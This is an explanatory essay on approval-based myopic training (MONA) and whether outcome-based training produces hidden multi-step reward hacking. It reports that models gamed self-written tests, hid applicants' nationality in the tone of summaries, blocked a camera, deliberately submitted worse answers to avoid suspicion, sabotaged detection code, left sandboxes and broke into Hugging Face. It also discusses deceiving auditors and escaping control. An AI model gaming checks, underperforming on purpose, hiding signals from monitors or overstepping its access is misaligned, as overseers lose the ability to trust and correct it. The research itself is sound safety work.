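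A plan that depends on a sealed workspace therefore needs stronger security as its AI gets better at hacking, even if the AI has no goal of escaping. The safest option is to have no outside connection at all. The research assistant would run on machines with no link to the cluster, and its experiments would run on separate machines that held no other team's work and no useful passwords. Developers would also have to record each session and discard any in which the assistant reached outside its workspace before using the rest for training. Otherwise, a breach that did no damage at the time could still teach the assistant to look for more.

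## What the experiments on approval-based training found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small experiments in which an AI could cheat over several steps. They trained the same systems with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, and gave both versions identical feedback. Any difference in the results therefore comes from how far back training credited later rewards to earlier actions, not from better supervision.

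### Writing tests and then passing them

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests, with instructions to consider only validity and correctness. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure the programs' actual quality, the team ran them on high-quality tests not used in training.

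Gemini 1.5 Flash was already too good at such problems to improve much, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary version tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tried whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was cheating outright. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA version's program called Python's sorting function.

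Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on the separate tests. Both sets of models tried the cheating strategy during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain why the MONA models didn't end up cheating.

Some details of the set-up made cheating especially rewarding. The reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so a model under ordinary training lost little by neglecting the tests. The length penalty also favoured returning a list unchanged over sorting it. But MONA's good result depended partly on the same penalty. Lindner told Filan that the team used it to discourage programs that list the expected answer to each test, a single-step cheat that MONA doesn't address.

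### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the loan experiment, the same model did the two-step task described earlier, summarising an application and then making a decision based only on the summary. In the invented applications, cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, but accepting all Welsh applicants and rejecting all English ones was always correct. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A frozen copy of the model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

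Over five runs of each method, MONA reached roughly 0.4. Ordinary training did better, which was possible only by using nationality. Yet both versions lost less than 0.002 points out of a possible 1 to the penalty. To confirm the cause, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary version's performance fell sharply, while the MONA version's stayed about the same.

The ordinary version conveyed the signal through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the team changed her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Farquhar notes in *Optimization around Control*, a short talk on the experiment, that even a human reviewer would find this hard to spot without seeing the two summaries side by side. In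 normal use, the reviewer would see only one.

The penalty made little difference. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed it, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary version of the model still hid the information in its wording. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before they trained it. Hidden reasoning can therefore develop even without a penalty for open reasoning, and a monitor's failure to detect it is weak evidence that it is absent.

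The team also tested how much the cheat depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the ordinary version's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with those of the trained one. Early in training, the untrained copy did almost as well, because the summaries' slanted tone swayed it too. Later the trained model did better, which suggests that it had learned to read signals in its own summaries and that the cheat had come to rely on both steps.

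Filan asked why the MONA version wrote useful summaries, since nothing rewarded it for including what the second step would need. Lindner said each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. The experiment therefore shows that cutting off reward from later steps can remove a cheat, but not that approval can guide a model through a task that needs planning. Filan also wondered whether a summary might accidentally reveal nationality, which the second step could then use. Lindner thought stronger training might make this happen even under MONA.

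### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a simple puzzle called Camera Dropbox, because language models were hard to train on longer tasks at the time. An agent moves around a small grid that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move, with a limit of 50 moves. The game ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can push in both if it first uses one to block the camera's view.

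Points for boxes come too late to guide individual moves, so the team needed a separate source of approval. They computed a well-behaved strategy, using a corrected reward that deducted a point for every box after the first. Approval for a move depended on the strategy's expected reward after that move. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the well-behaved strategy would still push in only one box.

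When the agent optimized over a single move, it did what the designers wanted. As the team lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves. In a variant with translucent boxes, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. A developer could use this relationship to give a system more foresight, but would need to know how long the shortest serious cheat would take. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers won't know this in practice and will have to estimate it conservatively.

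The team found the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training when they used a neural network. They then applied MONA to a network that already blocked the camera every time. It learned to push in one box instead, in about as many steps as a new network needed. This shows that MONA does more than keep a system from discovering the cheat.

The result is encouraging for MONA as a stopgap, since developers would probably apply it to a model that had already picked up habits from other training. But the network was trained with perfect approval and had only one bad habit to unlearn. A language model that had learned to make its cheating look good to the overseer could be much harder to correct.

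### How wrong the approval can be

A developer with a perfect strategy could just copy it, so the team also tested approval with random errors. The agent then often failed the puzzle when it optimized over a single move. A longer horizon made up for the errors, and the agent still solved the puzzle without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner told Filan that this range was something like five to fifteen moves. Larger errors narrowed the range by raising the shortest horizon that worked, but they hardly changed the horizon at which cheating began.

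Lindner was surprised by how little errors in the overseer's approval hurt, though frequent enough errors can still do harm. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval.

Random errors are also easier to cope with than the consistent mistakes people tend to make. Overrating a move one day and underrating it the next partly cancel out over training, but if an overseer always overrates neat-looking tests, training will keep reinforcing them. Lindner called random noise a fairly benign model of error and thought consistent biases could be a bigger problem. He doubted that such biases would often favour the first steps of a cheat, but considered the question open.

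Basing approval on outcomes caused problems even when the agent optimized over a single step. In a second version of the loan experiment, the team had a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision, then used the outcome as the summary's approval score. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on this signal without recognizing it. A developer short of expert reviewers might be tempted to use this method because it scores every step without human judgment.

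### An approval signal that had to be learned

Heath, an independent researcher, studied what happens when approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect strategy. In March 2026 he repackaged the public Camera Dropbox code and reproduced the original version of the puzzle, which uses no neural network. For the neural-network comparison he used Google DeepMind's released data, so the first two rows below confirm the published figures without new training runs.

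| Training | Moves in training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple statistical models. One estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run it never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

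The lack of cheating is therefore not very reassuring, because an agent that can barely get one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer trick of blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath makes the same point and suspects that the agent had too little training. It trained on 1,536 moves, or about 30 full-length games, compared with at least 20,000 in the original experiments. He also ran most settings only once, so luck could have affected the result.

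The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% also reflects two changes, a worse overseer and far less training. Training an agent with ideal approval for the same short time would show how much of the drop comes from the overseer. Heath notes that longer training with the learned overseer might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

Either way, the gap points to the main practical problem for a stopgap. Nobody will have a perfect strategy for alignment research from which to calculate approval, so developers will have to rely on overseers who make mistakes. If the approval is too vague to teach the system anything, it will be harmless but useless, and the developers will look for a more informative signal. The easiest one to get is how earlier attempts turned out, the same information that brought back cheating in the loan experiment. Heath's overseer had already learned from how games ended.

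### What remains untested

Neither language experiment went beyond two steps, whereas an AI research assistant might take hundreds. The team also designed all the tasks so that cheating would be possible, rewarded and easy to measure. This design was sensible for studying the mechanism, but it gives little evidence of how often MONA would help in ordinary work. The design also favoured MONA in comparisons of true performance, because the measured reward was always wrong in some important way. If developers can measure results well, MONA is more likely to reduce performance.

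Another language experiment, in an appendix to Farquhar and colleagues' paper, showed no such advantage. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and in one case signalled their limits through opening bids of 0.01 or 0.0001, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The team attributes this to the complicated training set-up. Because ordinary training did not end in collusion, the experiment could not show a benefit from MONA.

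The overseers were artificial too. In both language experiments, a frozen copy of the model being trained graded the steps, and the team imitated a less capable overseer by leaving something out of the copy's instructions. The experiments didn't involve humans judging the steps or an overseer assessing work from a clearly more capable system, and early transformative AI would require both.

No larger test of MONA appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes MONA among the remedies for cheating by AI agents. But in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) review nearly two years of research by their Google DeepMind safety team, and the only MONA work they mention is the original paper. They say the team now focuses more on getting its work into production.

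Researchers have become much more interested in scoring individual steps, but mostly because a single reward at the end of a task with hundreds of steps gives little indication of which ones helped. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, therefore describes step-level supervision and credit assignment as the field's central technical problem. Much of this work still rewards results. For example, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests rewarding a model for a correct answer only if every step of its reasoning is also correct.

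*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) offers some evidence about whether short-horizon feedback makes models less capable. It divides long texts into segments by meaning and trains Qwen and Llama models with supervision on each segment. These models wrote better and trained more efficiently than models trained with the same optimizer and a comparable budget. Short-horizon feedback can therefore help with long work, at least in writing, but the experiments did not measure whether the models cheated.

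Assigning credit in smaller units doesn't prevent cheating on its own. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games in which the visible reward differed from a hidden safety score. Training raised the visible reward without improving safety, and assigning credit more finely didn't solve the problem. The models quickly found a strategy that earned high visible reward and stopped exploring before they discovered a safe one. The experiment didn't test MONA, because no overseer judged whether the models' moves made sense.

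Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that his team had hoped for realistic demonstrations and started with much more complex tasks, but the agents of the time were too weak to learn them. He expected this to be much easier with newer models. As a follow-up, he preferred trying to build the best possible agent for a real task and comparing different kinds of approval along the way.

Filan suggested a cheaper experiment with the board game Go. Researchers would take a program about as good as a strong amateur, use its estimates of who is winning as the approval signal, and train a new player with MONA. The new player's strength would show how far a system can surpass its overseer, which none of the existing experiments measured. Lindner liked the idea and agreed that it wouldn't be especially hard, since open-source Go programs are available.

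## Whether outcome-based training produces the failure this would prevent

The MONA experiments showed that approval-based training can prevent multi-step cheating in tasks designed to allow it. Developers have reason to accept the drawbacks of this method only if ordinary outcome-based training also produces such cheating in practice and they would otherwise miss it. When they catch a model exploiting a badly built task, they can fix the task and keep rewarding results. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has asked for evidence that fixing tasks this way isn't enough.

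As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented multi-step reward hacking in a deployed system that went undetected at the time. Developers can search old transcripts for such cases, and Anthropic's scan found nothing as serious as the four breaches that prompted it. That is mildly reassuring, although a search for serious incidents could easily miss something like the slanted loan summaries in the MONA experiments.

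### Hacks that take one step

Much of the cheating researchers have caught in coding tasks is simple. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training, in which it decides to make a program report success whenever the input is empty. A single edit like this earns the reward, so MONA's cut-off doesn't prevent it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that means success. Once the model had learned these simple hacks, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the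 work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

This is probably the strongest evidence that reward hacking can lead to something worse, but it gives little support to process-based training, because the hacks needed only one step and the developers knew about them from the start. Avoiding tasks that reward cheating would have prevented the damage.

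A larger experiment from August 2026 found less spread. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production tasks they knew were hackable. In simulations, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task.

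Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) adds that Hacker-Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, much as the regular model would. It did these things only when the researchers said they would grade it and made the grader clearly visible. The essay takes this as a hopeful sign that the harm from training on automatically graded tasks may appear mostly in other graded tasks. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects the same, having seen plenty of overconfidence but no elaborate deception from recent models in everyday use. But a user might not notice a successful deception. An AI doing alignment research would also often be in a graded setting, with a test to pass or an experiment to complete.

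### Hacks that take several steps

Current models do sometimes carry out longer cheats. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

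The most dramatic case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #178* describes it as an attempt by OpenAI's agents to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the actions against Hugging Face. Leaving the test environment was useful only because it led to the answers, so this was a multi-step hack.

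People noticed all three during testing or internal use. They show that models will cheat over many steps, but they don't show that training rewarded multi-step cheating. Qi and colleagues conclude that frequent reward hacking during training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task. If short hacks are enough to teach that willingness, cutting off credit between steps wouldn't prevent it.

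The number of steps in a hack also depends on how developers divide the work. Højmark and colleagues observed versions of OpenAI's o3 opening the grading script before writing their code. MONA would remove the incentive to do this if each command were a step, but not if the whole coding task were one step.

Developers often notice these cheats because models write down what they are doing, but models may not keep doing so. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. A clean written record therefore doesn't rule out reasoning about the grader, though awareness of a grader isn't itself cheating. Mowshowitz thinks companies are now catching the severe incidents because models aren't trying very hard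 to hide them, and expects that to change.

### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure the tendency behind this kind of cheating. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model trying to satisfy either one will behave the same way.

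The team therefore set the grader's preferences against the users'. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy tended to write in the style it associated with the grader, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models may recognise the set-up as a test and pick the answer that looks good.

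The researchers applied this to four saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever authority it conflicted with. Choices that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

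They then replaced coding style with honesty. In a test called Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
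|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The 9% is striking because the model became much more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents described the leadership as preferring a finished task. In a second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, the late version was again far more sensitive than the early one to what it believed the grader wanted.

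Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause, but they didn't compare it with training on approval. A model trained on approval might learn to aim at its overseer's judgment in the same way, although it could gain approval for only one step at a time. The tested versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

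The effect also may not occur in every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

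A model can become more reward-seeking even if nobody rewards that trait directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple artificial learner. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions, but the researchers made an unrelated trait more common among the good actions. Training made the trait more frequent, and it made the trait rarer when the researchers made it more common among the bad actions.

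The authors describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is how strongly selection favours that attempt, and the bars mark averages. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and that these earn 0.6 points on average while the rest earn 0.5. If training favoured attempts in proportion to their points, that share would rise to about 23% after one round, because 0.12 of the average 0.52 points come from attempts with the trait. The equation also implies that a trait that never appears can't spread.

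In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against several kinds of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

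Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts. A trick that works on only one task can earn reward in all of them if they all use that task, but in only ten if they are spread evenly over 100 tasks. Working out what the grader is checking could help in all 1,000 either way, so variety favors it over the narrow trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, however rare it is at the start.

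This matters for the stopgap because developers train general-purpose models on a huge variety of tasks. The framework explains why aiming at a grader could spread, but it doesn't establish whether the result will be an elaborate scheme or just a habit of writing code that graders like. Training on approval would also involve many tasks and a judge that the model could benefit from studying.

### Christiano's warning

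Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents were a precursor of process-based training, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, published with an introduction by Robert Wiblin as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He said at the start that his most important sentence was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at around 50%. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

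His reason is that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Restrictions, and eventually the people who impose them, then become obstacles to a better score. In his view, the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

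Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. His argument identifies a weakness in relying on detection, since penalising the cheats that developers find may favour the ones they don't. But it is a forecast of where that process leads, not evidence that hidden multi-step hacking is already common.

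### Cheaper remedies

The most direct remedy is to repair or remove the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to do this, after the 2026 breaches revealed misalignment more severe than its pre-release audits had detected. It also added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Its newer models use resources outside their sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, but nobody has published how much of the improvement came from repairing tasks.

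Fixes can also be incomplete. According to MIRI, after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

Developers can also use "inoculation prompting", which adds a few words to the training instructions to tell the model that exploiting the task is acceptable in this setting, so that cheating no longer means defying the people it works for. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions the technique as one reason why models that aim at whatever training selects for are far from certain to arise. Højmark and colleagues are more cautious and cite later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable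 behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on good behaviour into an otherwise standard programme, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than models trained from the same starting point with the same computing power. Training on health questions alone improved the reward-hacking results too. However, a reward-seeking model would also do well on many such benchmarks if it could tell what they measured.

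All of these methods let developers keep rewarding results, so they probably reduce a model's ability much less than process-based training would. They are the obvious place to start for hacks that developers can find. They help less when the hack spoils the work and nobody can check the result. Suppose an AI research assistant picks an unusually easy dataset in its second experiment so that a safety method looks successful in its twentieth. Nobody would know which task to fix, and a model that had learned to treat such tricks as acceptable would still have produced a false result.

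## Which dangers remain when the training works as intended

With process-based training, the research assistant would get no reward in its twentieth experiment for having picked an easy dataset in its second. It could still pick the easy dataset because that made the second experiment look promising to the overseer. It might also want the twentieth experiment to succeed for reasons that did not come from its training. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that training rewards. It largely leaves out inner misalignment, where a system has bad aims of its own and only pretends to be aligned during training.

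### Steps that look better than they are

An overseer can reward a step only for how good it looks to her. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes therefore accepts that process-based supervision trains an AI to propose steps that look better than they are. The AI starts by explaining why it proposes a step, because overseers prefer proposals they can follow. He expects the explanations to become more elaborate over time, and then subtly manipulative. The AI may make up claims that overseers can't check.

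Imperfect auditing can cause this drift. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* explains that training discourages the misrepresentations raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so an accidental error can develop into skilled deception. Suppose a sound proposal for a safety experiment earns 7 points, while one with a hidden flaw earns 8 if the overseer misses the flaw and 2 if she finds it. If she finds half of all crude flaws, proposals with crude flaws average 5 points, and the assistant learns to avoid them. But if she finds only one in ten subtle flaws, proposals with subtle flaws average 7.4, and the assistant learns to prefer them to sound ones. Because she sees fewer crude flaws, she may conclude that the work is improving.

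Adding more overseers helps less if some are easier to fool than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied models trained on feedback from simulated users. They argue that maximising human feedback gives a model an incentive to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users. Similarly, an assistant that could tell which auditor would read its proposal might adapt its claims to mislead those who are easier to fool.

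Karnofsky replies that a habit of overselling proposals isn't the sort that leads to an AI escaping human control. An oversold plan for a cheaper lidar unit would waste the firm's money, but it would give the AI money or computing power only by accident. Byrnes tentatively agrees, and adds that manipulating auditors into giving a high score seems much less bad than manipulating them into helping the AI escape.

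The reply is weaker when the advice concerns alignment, which is the work the stopgap is meant for. Engineers find out that a lidar design is bad when they test the sensor, but developers may not find out that a method for detecting deceptive models is bad until they have relied on it to release a stronger system. This can happen if the assistant has merely learned that its overseers like promising results, even if it has no long-term goals. The harm then comes from its successor, which may not be under the same restrictions.

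Lindner told Filan that he is significantly more worried about multi-step reward hacking than about single-step reward hacking, and that he expects the multi-step kind to be more severe and much harder to fix. One reason is that an AI has far fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. Another is that a long series of steps can lead into situations that people don't understand at all, where they may trust the measured reward over their own judgment. If each step starts from a situation the overseer understands, she has a better chance of noticing that something is odd.

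Chatbots that flatter their users already do a mild version of this. The problem becomes serious for the stopgap when an AI can make mistakes in alignment research that specialists can't find in the time they have. That may happen before the AI matches those specialists in other respects, because finding a flaw in an experiment can take much longer than introducing one.

### Long-term goals under short-term rewards

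Byrnes worries more about goal misgeneralization. An auditor's opinion of an email depends partly on what she thinks it will lead to, so forecasting the email's effects helps an AI predict her opinion and score well. She will usually approve the emails it expects to turn out well, such as one likely to secure cheaper lasers. An AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does could then come to want the cheaper lasers as well as the approval. Byrnes thinks it would probably develop at least some such desires.

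Short-sighted rewards may not remove the AI's desire for later results. Byrnes concedes that training would discourage the AI from ever giving up approval now for a result later, but the two rarely conflict. If they favoured the same proposal in 999 audits out of 1,000, the desire for later results would lose the AI approval only once and could help it the rest of the time. He also expects a "finders keepers" effect, in which the first goal to fit the past rewards tends to stick even if other goals would fit equally well.

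The conflict appears when the AI faces a choice unlike any in training, such as a chance to get what it wants by escaping human control. A less capable AI would fail, and its developers could correct it. Byrnes worries that a sufficiently capable one could plan its way through an unfamiliar situation and succeed on the first try, before its developers could correct it.

Confinement doesn't stop the AI from learning the skills it would need for a takeover. When it thinks for hours before proposing a step, training rewards it for breaking problems into subgoals, inventing strategies, noticing its own confusion and working out how auditors will react. Byrnes says these skills may be all it needs to make its next proposal the first move in a takeover. His argument applies only if the AI does a lot of hidden thinking within each step. If it didn't, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal,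 but he would also doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

Karnofsky considers this less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended results. He gives significant weight to the possibility that goal misgeneralization wouldn't cause a disaster if developers had avoided reinforcing unintended outcomes, even if their attempts to shape the AI's motives by training its internal workings failed. He also suggests that process-based training may reduce the harm from an AI picking up a goal that merely resembles the intended one. Byrnes allows that this is possible, but says it would mean only that outcome-based training is even worse. That would still matter to Magma, which has to choose some method, but the company still wouldn't know whether the better method was safe enough to use.

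Christiano thinks process-based training is about as risky as imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy what people do, but might produce more competitive systems. He has said he would quickly change his mind if evidence showed that process-based training made deceptive alignment more likely at a given level of ability. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. The MONA experiments didn't measure deceptive alignment.

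### How safe imitation would be

Christiano's comparison is reassuring only if imitation is fairly safe, a question Karnofsky debated with Nate Soares of MIRI in late 2022. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes their example, in which developers build a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it could stand in for a leading alignment researcher. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one particular researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose this example because he thought it was relatively safe. A faithful copy of Alice would refuse to do what Alice refuses to do, and nobody would be pushing the model towards superhuman feats.

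Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI for research this advanced would be dangerous by default. He argued that early on, the model can predict Alice from shallow patterns, such as that she starts on a new neuron when she finishes the last. But in important research, Alice sometimes gets stuck and has to rethink the project. To predict her then, the model needs general habits such as gathering knowledge, keeping options open and removing obstacles. These habits are useful for almost any goal, including a bad one. Research also involves asking what one is really trying to achieve, and a model that asks this often enough may end up with different goals.

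Alice's decency is harder to learn from the same text. Someone who secretly planned to conquer the world wouldn't murder strangers for their money either, because that would be a poor way to pursue the plan. Much of Alice's good behaviour is therefore consistent with almost any goal, and a model can predict it without acquiring her reasons. Soares expected models to become capable enough to be dangerous well before they learned to avoid harm reliably in unfamiliar situations.

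Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely than Soares did. Even a 20% chance that the imagined training would produce a safe and powerful AI would make him think developers might get lucky with more realistic methods. Byrnes mostly agrees with Karnofsky, but only because almost all of the imagined training is imitation. He thinks process-based training weakens that argument for safety if it allows long hidden thinking, because the training would accept a proposal that looks good however alien the thinking behind it.

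In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith raises the related concern that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if each episode is short. MONA fits this description fairly well, because the overseer rewards a single step for its value to a long project. Christiano's comparison therefore seems most plausible when an AI does little hidden thinking between judgments and proposes the kind of step a person might have taken.

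### Planning that nobody rewarded

Richard Ngo makes a more general objection in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Myopic training rewards an AI for one step at a time, but the AI may still think further ahead. If the overseer approves of whatever helps a project most in the long run, the AI may have to plan the rest of the project to find the step she will like best.

Ngo supports this with a short piece of algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ the situation that follows. One can then define a reward

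$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over the whole task will choose the same actions as one that maximises $M$ at each step. Suppose the current step earns 6 points of approval, the best action in the next and final step earns 8, and $\gamma$ is 1. The first reward is 6 − 8 = −2 and the second is 8, so the total is 6, the same as the approval for the current step. Any approval scheme therefore has a long-term counterpart with the same ideal behaviour, and Ngo concludes that short-sighted training offers no inherent protection against dangerous plans.

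The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the rewards developers actually use are as safe as approval. The formula subtracts whatever the agent would gain by reaching a situation where approval is easy to get. Ordinary rewards, such as profit or the number of tests passed, have no such correction. Critics of the essay also pointed out that even an agent acting at random maximises some reward, so such an equivalence is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

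Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates each paragraph by how well she expects the book to sell. To rate the first paragraph, she imagines the rest of the book. If the AI plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda, and she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her before the AI has written it. If it does, she rates the opening slightly higher, which reinforces the plan to manipulate her.

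She could avoid this by predicting the book only in outline. Ngo replies that she then couldn't supervise difficult work either. An AI building a rocket has to choose particular nuts and bolts months before launch, and she can't reward the right choice unless she foresees how the parts will fit together. He thinks her predictions are unlikely to be detailed enough to supervise rocket building but too vague for propaganda to work on her. The dilemma is less severe where she can check a bolt against an established standard, but much of alignment research has no such standards.

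Rohin Shah, later a member of the MONA team, agreed with Ngo that this kind of training probably won't make an AI think short-sightedly, but he saw a different benefit. A small mistake in a long-term reward can favour a disaster, whereas a small mistake in approval probably won't. In his example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race, using moves that no human would have approved.

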